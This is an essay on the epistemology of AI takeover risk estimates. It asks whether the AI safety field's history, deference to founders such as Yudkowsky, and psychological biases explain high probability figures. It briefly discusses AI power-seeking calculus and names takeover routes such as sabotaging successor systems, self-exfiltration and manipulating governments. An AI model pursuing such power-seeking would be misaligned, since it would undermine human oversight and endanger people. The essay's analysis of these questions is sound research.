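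Why someone estimates 25% rather than 2% is a separate question from why they worry about takeover rather than misuse. A man's taste for modern drama may explain why he saw a modern play instead of the old one next door, but not why he went out rather than staying at home. Similarly, a habit of thinking about takeover could explain why someone blames it for most AI catastrophes without explaining why they expect a catastrophe at all. Either story explains the 25% only if working on takeover, or learning about it from these founders, also raised people's estimates of the probability.

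*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher in the field whose estimate was nonetheless low, since he was fairly sure that alignment would turn out fine by default. People told him that he surely couldn't be more than 99% certain, and should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The essay objects that people should take notice when their top priority becomes arguably a hundred times less important. They were pressing him on his choice of work, and their argument would keep someone in the field whether that person's estimate was 1% or 25%.

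Neither story shows whether takeover is likely. If an AI could easily seize power by many routes, it would risk little by trying. If most attempts would fail, it would have to weigh a small chance of success against the consequences of getting caught, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that this makes its choice much more complicated. The field's history can explain why the founders assumed that takeover would be easy, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

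The history could affect the risk itself, because people worried about AI risk helped found several leading AI companies and may have made AI safer or brought dangerous systems closer. The history would then be one of the causes of the risk, whereas the critics use it to explain a mistake about the risk.

### Whether the founders passed on a number

The main objection to separating these questions is that the same cause can be the answer to several of them. The dentists' son might have learnt from his parents both to think about teeth and to believe that half of all children need a filling by the age of ten, in which case his upbringing would explain the figure as well as the interest. The founders of AI safety could likewise have passed on an estimate of the probability of takeover along with their interest in the subject.

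Ben Garfinkel describes how a deference cascade might cause this. Newcomers tend to defer to someone like Yudkowsky, who has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone else, and other people then defer to the newcomers. Yudkowsky recalls putting the probability of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, which Garfinkel thinks was far more than the arguments of the time could support. By 2022 Yudkowsky put it at virtually 100%.

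Suppose that the evidence alone would lead Dev, Erin and Farah each to an estimate of 10%, and that a founder says 90%. Dev averages his view with the founder's and says 50%. Erin has never read the founder, but she averages her view with Dev's and says 30%. Farah averages hers with Dev's and Erin's and also says 30%. Farah thinks she has consulted two independent people, but both of their estimates are partly based on the founder's. All three have at least tripled their estimates without comparing the likelihood of takeover with that of misuse.

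Garfinkel also suggests that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. He was then worried about deliberate misuse, and hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive first and prevent it. His concern later moved from misused nanotechnology to misaligned AI, but he still expected disaster. If his temperament is behind these predictions, it explains his high probability of disaster better than his focus on AI takeover.

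Garfinkel describes his own examples as cherry-picked. He later conceded that he hadn't properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's long experience, and so hadn't shown how far people should defer to Yudkowsky.

Even if Yudkowsky's estimate is biased, other people needn't copy it. A commenter on the essay agreed that he tends to be overconfident, but wanted people to give more weight to the general direction of his views than to almost anyone else's. The commenter argued that, for large questions about the future, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, rather than how probable they are. Someone who followed this advice would take AI takeover risk seriously without adopting Yudkowsky's probability for it.

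Garfinkel answered that the community had largely settled whether to take AI risk seriously but also needed a good estimate of it, because it matters a great deal whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. As evidence that people defer to Yudkowsky, he pointed to the strong reaction to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky talked about dying "with dignity" but made no significant new arguments. The reaction is weak evidence that people copy his number, because an essay can upset people without changing their estimates.

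If people copy a prominent person's estimate, their own estimates should change when that person's does. A good test would ask the same people for their estimates shortly before and after a prominent person announces a new figure without new arguments. Yudkowsky's rise from 50% to nearly 100% isn't a good test, because AI improved enormously over the same years, which could have raised anyone's estimate.

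Copying should also produce differences between people who do the same work. Suppose two groups of engineers look for hidden objectives in models. One group came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing and typically says 60%, while the other came through university courses and typically says 8%. Their different teachers might explain that gap, but their shared subject can't. The case for copying would be stronger still if Yudkowsky's readers who work on biological weapons also said 60%, because their estimates would then follow his whatever their subject.

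Yudkowsky's readers might still have found his arguments convincing, so a survey would also have to ask for their reasons. Garfinkel reports that many people in the field no longer find the arguments for a sudden takeoff compelling. If someone based a high estimate on those arguments, then gave them up, found no others, and kept the estimate, they would probably be repeating a number.

### Different estimates from people with the same focus

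Estimates vary widely among people who focus on misaligned AI. Yudkowsky's was near 100% in 2022, while Christiano's and Davidson's 2023 estimates for takeover were around 20%. The estimate of the researcher who expected alignment to turn out fine was presumably far lower. Garfinkel thought that misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, though he also argued that a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be.

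In one of van Fraassen's examples, a mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when her other sons don't, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone in the mayor's country club has had untreated syphilis, it can't explain why he is the member who has paresis. Similarly, people in AI safety share the same founders and much the same subject, so these can't by themselves explain why one says 20% and another 99%. If most of them were repeating Yudkowsky's number, their estimates would cluster near it, but Christiano's and Davidson's were about a fifth of it.

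The variety doesn't rule out a bias that affects everyone. If every member of the club has syphilis, it can't explain why the mayor got paresis and the others didn't, but the mayor wouldn't have paresis without it. Suppose the field's history has tripled the odds that each person in it gives to takeover. Someone who would have said 2% now says about 6%, someone who would have said 10% says 25%, and someone who would have said 50% says 75%. They still disagree widely even though every estimate has risen, so we have to look outside the field to detect the bias.

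Lipton argues that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. We can't observe that, so we compare him with Jones. The critics claim that the same people, with the same evidence but a different history, would say 2%. We can't observe that either, so the best available comparison is with people who understand AI but didn't come to it through AI safety.

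Their estimates also vary. The median AI researcher in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Hinton, who spent most of his career on neural networks rather than AI safety, gives takeover a chance of up to 20%, close to Christiano's figure. Neither is an ideal comparison, because Hinton, and probably many AI researchers, had come across the field's arguments by 2023.

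The field's estimates could also differ from outsiders' because of who decides to join. Suppose 1,000 people hear about AI risk, and 100 of them think takeover is 25% likely while the other 900 think it is 2% likely. If only the 100 take jobs in the field, its median estimate will be 25%, even though joining hasn't changed anyone's mind. This selection would explain why the field's median is higher than other people's, but not why any particular member says 25%.

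Estimates from the same people before and after they joined would help to separate these explanations. In the 2020 survey, most respondents said they had lowered their estimate of the superintelligence scenario after entering the field, which is a little evidence against the idea that membership steadily strengthens belief in the founders' scenario. But respondents were relying on memory, and they may have been thinking of the scenario's share of the risk, which can fall because other catastrophes have come to seem more likely.

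## When the origin of an estimate is a reason to revise it

Even if the critics showed that the field's history shaped its members' estimates of takeover risk, they would still have to show that the members should revise those estimates. Philosophers have mostly discussed this step when asking whether the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs is a reason to doubt them. For example, parents who felt a duty to look after their children left more descendants, so natural selection could have produced the belief in that duty whether or not the duty is real.

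The argument can also rest on a causal account other than evolution. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* quotes several philosophers who think any such account would work just as well, so long as it doesn't assume that the belief is true. The history of a research field could be such an account.

### The argument in premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

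- Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process is off track, meaning that it doesn't track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

A coin toss does not track the truth, and neither does the admiration of a mother who would have admired her son just as much if he had done the opposite.

Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with whether it is true. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no reason to doubt the theory. Kahane therefore takes the causal premise of a debunking argument to require that the off-track process exclude any influence that would have tracked the truth.

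He also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. If the disease only drew Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, it doesn't undermine the belief. The belief also survives if the disease produced it but Marx then found good reasons for it and kept believing because of them. But if the disease also made bad reasons look good to him, his reasons came from the same off-track source as the belief.

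Even a successful argument of this kind shows only that a person's grounds for a belief were bad, and better grounds may be available. A critic who wants people to change their minds must also establish a third premise, that the belief has no independent support. Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, describes a similar condition in arguments from disagreement, which require people to give up a belief only if they have no independent evidence on the question.

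In ethics the third premise is often easy to defend. The belief that pain is bad in itself seems to rest on intuition, so if someone discredits the intuition, the belief may have no other support. Experiments on AI systems, by contrast, can support a forecast about AI or count against it. But part of a forecast may still rest on intuition. Hinton calls such numbers gut feelings, and a person could have excellent reasons to take takeover seriously but only a feeling that 25% is a better estimate than 10%. A debunking argument could then undermine her choice of number without undermining her reasons for concern.

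### The largest share of the risk

The debunking argument is fairly strong against the belief that takeover has the largest share of the risk. The founders described takeover in detail years before most of the alternatives became prominent. Someone dividing up the risk in 2012 would have had one well-developed scenario and only rough ideas of the others, so the founders' interests could easily have determined which scenario got the largest share.

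The order in which a few writers developed their scenarios is also a poor guide to which catastrophe is most likely. Defenders could reply that these writers started with takeover because they had compared the dangers and found it the most probable. The order would then be some evidence of which catastrophe is most likely, and critics would have to show that the writers chose takeover for some other reason, such as finding it more interesting.

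The researchers in the 2020 survey presumably lacked strong independent support for how they divided the risk, since they typically had little confidence in their answers. Researchers have since described coups and other forms of power concentration in more detail, so someone who makes the comparison today may have better support.

If all three premises hold for a particular person, she has no good reason to rank takeover first. Kahane stresses that debunking arguments are purely negative, so they don't give her a reason to rank it second either.

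### A 25% chance of takeover

The causal premise is harder to support when the same history is used against a 25% estimate, because the history explains that number only if it also pushed people's estimates up. Kahane warns that causal premises make very ambitious empirical claims, and he regards well-known historical examples, such as Nietzsche's account of the origins of Christian morality, as sketchy speculation at best. What AI safety researchers worked on is much better documented than that, but how they arrived at their estimates is not.

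Deference to the founders could have raised the estimates, but it would seldom explain an estimate in Kahane's strict sense. For example, Farah, the invented forecaster, raised her estimate from the 10% that the evidence supported to 30% because of her friends' views. The founder's 90% had a weight of only one quarter in her final estimate (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%). The evidence had the other three quarters of the weight, so the facts could still strongly affect her estimate.

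Farah should still revise her estimate, since it is three times what the evidence supports. Kahane's premises suit beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't, but an irrelevant influence can distort a probability by any amount. A critic of the 25% estimate therefore only has to show that the founders' influence explains part of it.

The epistemic premise is also harder to establish for a probability. If a reader comes across the founders' arguments by chance, checks them and finds them convincing, chance explains only how she came across them, and her checking may well track the truth. Even copying the founders' number could track the truth if they were good forecasters, so Yudkowsky's past predictions are relevant. The field's history can't settle whether independent support remains, because that depends on the premises people give for their estimates and on what researchers have since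 found out about AI systems.

### Agreement as evidence

The history does more to weaken the argument that takeover must be a serious risk because so many people in the field think so. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on a parallel case. Most people would rather have a great pain in their past than a smaller one in their future, and evolution can explain why. Parfit thought the explanation leaves open whether this preference is rational, but that nobody can defend the preference on the grounds that everyone shares it, because everyone would share it even if it were irrational. Kahane thinks this concedes too little, since the explanation can also undermine a belief that rests on intuition alone.

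Selection can make agreement weaker evidence without changing anyone's mind. Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan's point about the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever pleasant experiences they want. Most philosophers think the example refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, but few of them become philosophers.

The leaders at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or disempowerment. This is weaker evidence than the same median from 59 randomly chosen experts would be, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely become leaders in the field. An attendee with good arguments for her own estimate can keep it, but she shouldn't be much reassured that other attendees agree with her.

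### Why origins might matter

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

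*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses the term "irrelevant influence" for a factor that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether it is true, such as Cohen's choice of university. If every such influence discredited the beliefs it affected, hardly any beliefs would be credible. Yet some, such as hypnosis, clearly should make a person doubt the resulting belief.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a harmless case. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. His memory is both the cause of his belief and his reason for it. When people say "You just believe that because you went to Oxford", they point to a cause that isn't a reason. White doubts that learning about such a cause adds a new kind of reason to revise a belief. As Vavova describes his view, these worries get their force from other things, such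 as disagreement. On this view, Cohen, who went to Oxford, should be troubled that capable people at Harvard considered the same arguments and came to the opposite conclusion.

If White is right, someone who puts the probability of AI takeover at 25% should check the arguments for her estimate and take into account that many AI researchers give much lower figures for AI catastrophe. Once she has done both, a detailed account of who founded the field and why gives her no further reason to change the number.

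Vavova thinks the origin of a belief can matter in its own right, because it can be evidence of error. In her main example, a participant in an experiment watches a video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. She finds the data compelling and gets her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to say that, for half the participants, the video contained subliminal cues that made them read the data in a particular way. The experimenters can't tell her which half she was in.

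The participant can't reasonably conclude that she saw the video without the cues because the data seemed compelling, since the email gives her reason to doubt that very impression. An experimenter could also wonder whether someone had secretly influenced her, but she has no evidence that anyone did, whereas the participant knows there is a 50% chance that she was influenced.

Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The reason must be independent of both the belief and the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter principle, on which people must also revise whenever they lack independent reason to think themselves reliable. Nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them, so the stricter principle would lead to scepticism about almost everything.

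The mere possibility that other founders would have produced other estimates leaves people in AI safety in the experimenter's position. They would be in the participant's position if they had evidence that something had distorted their estimates. Vavova imagines such evidence in Cohen's case. If W. V. Quine, the leading opponent of the distinction at Harvard, had been very charismatic, and A. J. Ayer, its defender at Oxford, had been dull, Cohen could have concluded that Harvard's students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charisma. He would then have had less reason to worry about his own view.

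Evidence that many of Yudkowsky's readers copied his number, together with a record of overconfident predictions, would give those readers good independent reason to distrust their estimates. They couldn't restore their confidence by rereading the arguments and finding them still convincing, but they could find out what people who had never heard of Yudkowsky thought of the arguments, or how well the arguments had predicted the behaviour of later AI systems. The same evidence would matter much less to someone who had come to the subject some other way.

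Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can permit more than one rational response. If the evidence about AI permits any estimate of takeover risk from 5% to 30%, someone whose estimate is 25% could rationally keep it while admitting that a different mentor would have led her to 10%. Vavova replies that an irrelevant influence can also make people violate their own standards. If she starts every other forecast from how often similar things have happened but makes an exception for takeover, she should be suspicious of her 25% even if the evidence permits it.

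Mogensen, like White, traces the worry to disagreement. But sometimes nobody disagrees, a difficulty Mogensen addresses in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016). In White's example, Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. According to Klenk, Mogensen answers that disagreement that is absent for arbitrary reasons can matter as much as actual disagreement. In his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), Mogensen rejects the most prominent evolutionary arguments against morality but defends one based on this sort of arbitrariness. He suggests that human morality reflects accidents of ancestry, as a whale's horizontal tail does.

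Klenk objects that imagined opponents matter only if they are epistemic peers, meaning people about as well placed as we are to judge the question. Humans with a slightly different evolutionary history would still share many of our moral beliefs. Creatures with a very different history might disagree with us about everything, but they wouldn't be our peers.

Imagining a different history of AI safety raises a similar problem. If the field's founders had been only slightly different people, its estimates might have been much the same. If biologists and constitutional lawyers had founded it, and its members had never studied how companies train AI, they might have put the probability of takeover at 2%, but they would have been poorly placed to judge. They would surely have paid more attention to pandemics and coups, but people can do that without disagreeing about how likely takeover is.

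Real disagreements are easier to use. On Mogensen's account, someone who puts the probability of AI takeover at 25% should move towards equally well-placed people who disagree with her, unless she has independent evidence that settles the matter. Meeting a peer halfway would take her down to 15% if the peer were at 5%, or up to 35% if the peer were at 45%. She can't learn from the field's history who her peers are or what probability they assign.

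### How far to revise

If a critic does find evidence that something distorted an estimate, the size of the revision depends on two quantities. Let r be the chance that the estimate ignored the facts, and let f be the estimate that the remaining evidence supports. If the old estimate ignored the facts, f should replace it. If it didn't, the old estimate can stand. Weighting these two possibilities by their chances gives:

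new estimate = r × f + (1 − r) × old estimate

A discovery about where an estimate came from can lower or raise it, depending on what the remaining evidence supports. For example, someone has an old estimate of 25% and thinks there is a 40% chance that she formed it without regard to the facts, so r = 0.4. If the remaining evidence supports 5%, her new estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%. If it supports 40%, her new estimate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%.

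| Chance that the 25% ignored the facts (r) | New estimate if f = 5% | New estimate if f = 25% | New estimate if f = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 25% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 40% |

The value of r determines how far the estimate moves towards f, and f determines the direction. For the woman whose pill made her expect the bridge to collapse, r was 1, and if she knew only that few bridges collapse, f was very low.

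A story about why the field emphasizes takeover provides neither quantity. It might justify 90% confidence that the founders' interests determined which catastrophe the field studied most. But this 90% isn't r, because r concerns the origin of the probability estimate. A researcher might have chosen her subject entirely because of the founders and still have reached her estimate of 25% through her own work on AI systems. The story doesn't provide f either, because it contains no evidence about AI systems. Without f, nobody can tell whether the estimate should go up or down.

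Critics who expect a large reduction assume that f is low. They could defend this by pointing out that no AI has ever taken over the world and that most predicted catastrophes never happen. Someone who thinks f is high could point out that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, with imperfect methods for controlling them. Both sides would then be arguing about AI and the record of past predictions, and could do so without mentioning the field's founders.

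If years in the field have made takeover seem likely to a person who has to judge f for herself, they may also make the remaining evidence seem to support a high number. Vavova's requirement of independence suggests she should get f from evidence or people that the suspected influence hasn't reached.

The formula also treats the old estimate as either worthless or sound, whereas Farah's was partly distorted. Someone who knows the direction and size of a distortion can remove it. If working in the field has tripled the odds she gives to takeover, she can divide them by three, which lowers an estimate of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9).

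This would be the best outcome for the critics, since they could ask for a definite reduction without a separate argument for f. But they would need evidence that concentrating on takeover raises people's estimates of its probability, and a rough measure of how much. Vavova makes the general point that people can't usually correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them.

### Low estimates have origins too

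Defenders of high estimates can reply that low estimates also have causes unrelated to the truth. People at AI companies profit from the technology, and they might face stricter regulation if the public feared a takeover. Engineers are used to systems that fail in ordinary, fixable ways. Many people are reluctant to believe in changes much larger than any they have lived through. Selection may also play a part, because people who think AI is likely to seize power may refuse to help build it, leaving the industry with people who are less worried. As Kahane notes, a belief and its opposite can both have debunking explanations.

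Commercial interest is difficult to use as an explanation because people cite it for both high and low estimates of the risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) examines the complaint that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies by attracting investment, weakening calls for regulation and distracting people from the harm that AI already does. Companies would then have a reason to exaggerate the risk as well as a reason to play it down. To explain a particular person's estimate, a critic would have to show which motive was stronger.

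Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and the faster development then made more people worry. They also point out that the signatories of a well-known statement on AI risk included academics and members of civil society, many of whom don't share the executives' potential interests.

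Even if both sides' estimates have debunking explanations, some estimates can still be better than others. Suppose two engineers inspect the same bridge. One works for the company that built it and puts the chance of a collapse within ten years at 1%. The other works for a company that sells repairs and puts it at 30%. A town council that learns who employs them should trust both numbers less, but it shouldn't decide that 1%, 30% and 90% are equally reasonable, or settle on 50% because it doesn't know whom to believe. It can still get direct evidence about the bridge by having someone measure the cracks.

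Applying the formula to both sides gives a similar result. Suppose one person puts the risk of takeover at 25% and another at 2%, each has a 40% chance of having ignored the facts, and the remaining evidence supports 10%. Their new estimates are 19% and 5.2%, which are closer together but still different. If the remaining evidence supported 1% instead, both would lower their estimates, to 15.4% and 1.6%. So even when both estimates are equally suspect, the two people shouldn't necessarily settle on a number between them.

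Equal suspicion does justify less confidence in all the estimates. A person can be less confident in an estimate of 25% without moving it towards 50%, by treating a wider range of numbers as reasonable and being more willing to change her estimate when new evidence arrives.

The suspicion may also be stronger for one side than the other. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) argue in *Evolution, utilitarianism, and normative uncertainty* that evolutionary considerations could debunk belief in utilitarianism and still increase its practical importance, if they undermined belief in competing theories even more.

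Suppose a minister has two advisers, who put the risk of AI takeover at 25% and 2%. She trusts them equally, so she settles on 13.5%. Then she learns that career interests have affected both advisers' judgement, but the second's far more. If she now gives the first adviser three times as much weight as the second, her estimate rises to about 19%, even though she has learnt of a reason to trust each of them less. So a critic who cites the field's history as a reason to doubt high estimates has to compare how much that history influenced them with the influences on low estimates.

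People who make this comparison have an obvious interest in the result. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks how often people can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. By Vavova's standard, someone who puts the risk at 25% would need a reason other than the sceptics' low estimates to think them more biased than she is. The sceptics would need the same kind of reason to dismiss her.

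Both sides also give arguments, which people can assess without knowing what led anyone to accept them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what.

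The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people's own AI assistants would filter out other systems' attempts to manipulate them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to questions such as how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

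Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them, so some of these arguments may be rationalisations. But a rationalisation can still contain a good argument. Researchers can test how well AI assistants resist manipulation, or how easily people recover from AI failures, without knowing why LeCun is an optimist or Yampolskiy a pessimist.

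## How emphasis can change a probability estimate

The critics' inference would be much stronger if years of thinking about takeover raised people's estimates of how likely it is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how attention to a danger affects judgements of its size, mostly by asking about things like fatal diseases and cars that won't start. Critics can use these results to argue in several ways that the field's interests have influenced its estimates. Some of the effects would mostly increase takeover's share of the risk, while others would raise or lower its absolute level.

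### Vivid dangers and first numbers

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or imagine examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It often works, because common events tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. But a film such as *Jaws* makes shark attacks easier to imagine without making them more common. Someone who has spent ten years reading about AI takeovers can picture one in detail, and may therefore think it more likely than a catastrophe she has rarely thought about.

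In a classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters to compare pairs of causes of death in the United States. People could usually pick the more common cause when it was at least twice as common, but they made some very large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students thought stroke was the more common cause. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

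In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of deaths per year from each of 41 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told another that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. The table gives some of the average answers, using geometric means so that a few huge answers don't dominate.

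| Cause of death | Deaths per year in official statistics | Estimate by the group told 50,000 | Estimate by the group told 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |

These answers combine two errors. People generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some particular causes and underestimated others relative to that pattern. The pattern predicts that the group told 50,000 would estimate about 4,000 deaths for a cause as common as homicide, but their homicide estimate was more than twice that. Their diabetes estimate was about a third of what the pattern predicts.

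People can overestimate a risk relative to other risks and still underestimate its absolute level, as they did with homicide. They thought homicide killed about four times as many Americans as diabetes, when it killed half as many. But they also put the number of homicides at less than half the true figure. If a critic had persuaded them that homicide got too much attention, and they had lowered their estimate in response, it would have been even less accurate.

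The reference figure, by contrast, moved most estimates in the same direction. The group told 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and its figures for homicide and diabetes were both more than twice the other group's. But the ratio of homicide to diabetes was similar, at 3.9 in one group's estimates and 3.6 in the other's. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the number they had heard, starting from it and adjusting too little. Anchoring can therefore change the level of every risk on a list while leaving their relative sizes much the same.

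People who follow the AI debate can find anchors at both extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. A newcomer to the field whose colleagues talk about 20% and 50% has a high anchor, while an engineer whose colleagues joke about the idea has a low one. Anchoring could therefore inflate estimates within the field and deflate them outside it.

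### Does coverage distort judgement?

The link between attention and people's errors about particular causes of death is less certain than the errors themselves. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises a study in which Barbara Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months for a year. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a similar imbalance today, with homicide and terrorism drawing attention away from chronic disease.

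People's errors resembled the newspapers'. Once Combs and Slovic had adjusted for how common each cause of death really was, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. The coverage may have caused the errors, but as Slovic and colleagues point out, newspapers may also print what their readers already think is important. Similarly, people in AI safety may think takeover is likely because they read so much about it, or they may write so much about it because they think it is likely.

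The psychological result also faces a serious challenge. *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* (Pachur, 2024) analysed the 1978 data together with data from later replications. The media consistently overreported dramatic deaths, but only the original data showed people reliably overestimating dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. If Pachur is right, people can read distorted coverage for years without absorbing the distortion. Critics who appeal to availability therefore need evidence from the AI case, because even the textbook example is in doubt.

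If vividness distorts someone's judgement, a warning may not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group about the effects of publicity, memory and imagination, and asked them to correct earlier participants' answers to 19 pairs of causes that people had badly misjudged. On average, 53.8% of their answers were improvements, against 52.4% in a group that received no explanation. A safety researcher may therefore know about availability and still not have corrected for it.

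Slovic and colleagues also suggest that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. This would raise the level as well as the share. Their example is the scientists who warned the public in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. People first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then the speculation grew, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

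The DNA story closely parallels AI safety, whose founders also publicised a danger that nobody had observed. But it is about the reaction of the public, who mostly knew the subject from the news. We can't infer from it whether specialists who discuss a hypothetical danger for years come to overrate it or learn enough to dismiss the weaker scenarios.

### What is on the list

The alternatives people see can also affect their estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (2012, reprinted from 1978), using diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some participants saw a diagram with six kinds of problem and a category for all others. Others saw only three of the six, plus the category for all others. Everyone divided 100 starting failures among the categories they saw.

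| Cause of the failure | Full diagram (93 people) | Shortened diagram (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system, ignition or mischief | 39% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

People with the shortened diagram should have put 47% under "all other problems", which now had to include ignition faults and everything else the experimenters had left out. They put 14% there and attributed most of the failures from the omitted causes to the causes still shown. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did only a little better. The sixteen who saw the shortened diagram attributed 22% of failures to other problems, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full one implied 44%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller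 errors of this kind but still made them.

This is probably the critics' best evidence about takeover's share of AI risk. Someone dividing up AI risk in 2010 had a detailed account of takeover and a vague category for everything else. If she reasoned like the participants, she gave takeover much of the probability that should have gone to coups, wars and engineered pandemics.

The effect on the absolute level is harder to predict. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. They had reassigned some failures from the missing causes to the battery and forgotten others. With the shares in the table, the judged total would have to fall by 39% to return the battery estimate to its original level (0.43 × 0.61 = 0.26). A field that neglects coups may therefore exaggerate takeover's share of the risk while underestimating the total, so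 its estimate of takeover could be too high, too low or about right.

### How much detail each possibility gets

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram presented it as two separate branches. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this more generally by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description brings more examples to mind.

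In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis depends on how much support people can find for it and for its alternative:

judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

A forecaster who finds 1 unit of support for takeover and 9 for no takeover will estimate a 10% chance of takeover. A colleague might then split takeover into several routes, such as systems sabotaging their successors, copying themselves onto outside computers, or manipulating governments. If the extra detail raises the support for takeover to 2 units, her estimate will rise to 18% (2 ÷ 11). Another colleague might instead describe ways takeover could fail to happen, such as developers building obedient systems, monitors catching disobedient ones, or governments delaying the most dangerous projects. If that raises the support for no takeover from 9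 units to 18 while takeover stays at 1, her estimate will fall to about 5% (1 ÷ 19).

This gives the critics a plausible account of how emphasis could raise the absolute estimate. AI safety researchers have spent years working out how a takeover might happen, so a reader of their scenarios sees far more ways to reach disaster than ways to reach 2100 without one. But a longer description can also correct an error. If the forecaster had never thought of a system sabotaging its successor, and this could happen, her original 10% was too low. A critic who calls the increase a bias has to show that the forecaster gave the extra routes too much probability.

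One explanation for the effect is that people take a detailed description as a hint from the experimenter. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to treat the digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford University made a similar mistake about a hypothetical emergency room patient, so expertise didn't prevent it.

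### Equal shares as a starting point

Even a list without detailed descriptions can influence an estimate, because people tend to start by giving each item an equal share of the probability. Someone asked "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start near 1/2. If asked "Which day will be hottest?", she may think of seven possibilities and start near 1/7 for Sunday. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen report five studies in which people moved too little from equal shares. They found the effect even among leading experts in decision analysis, although it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject.

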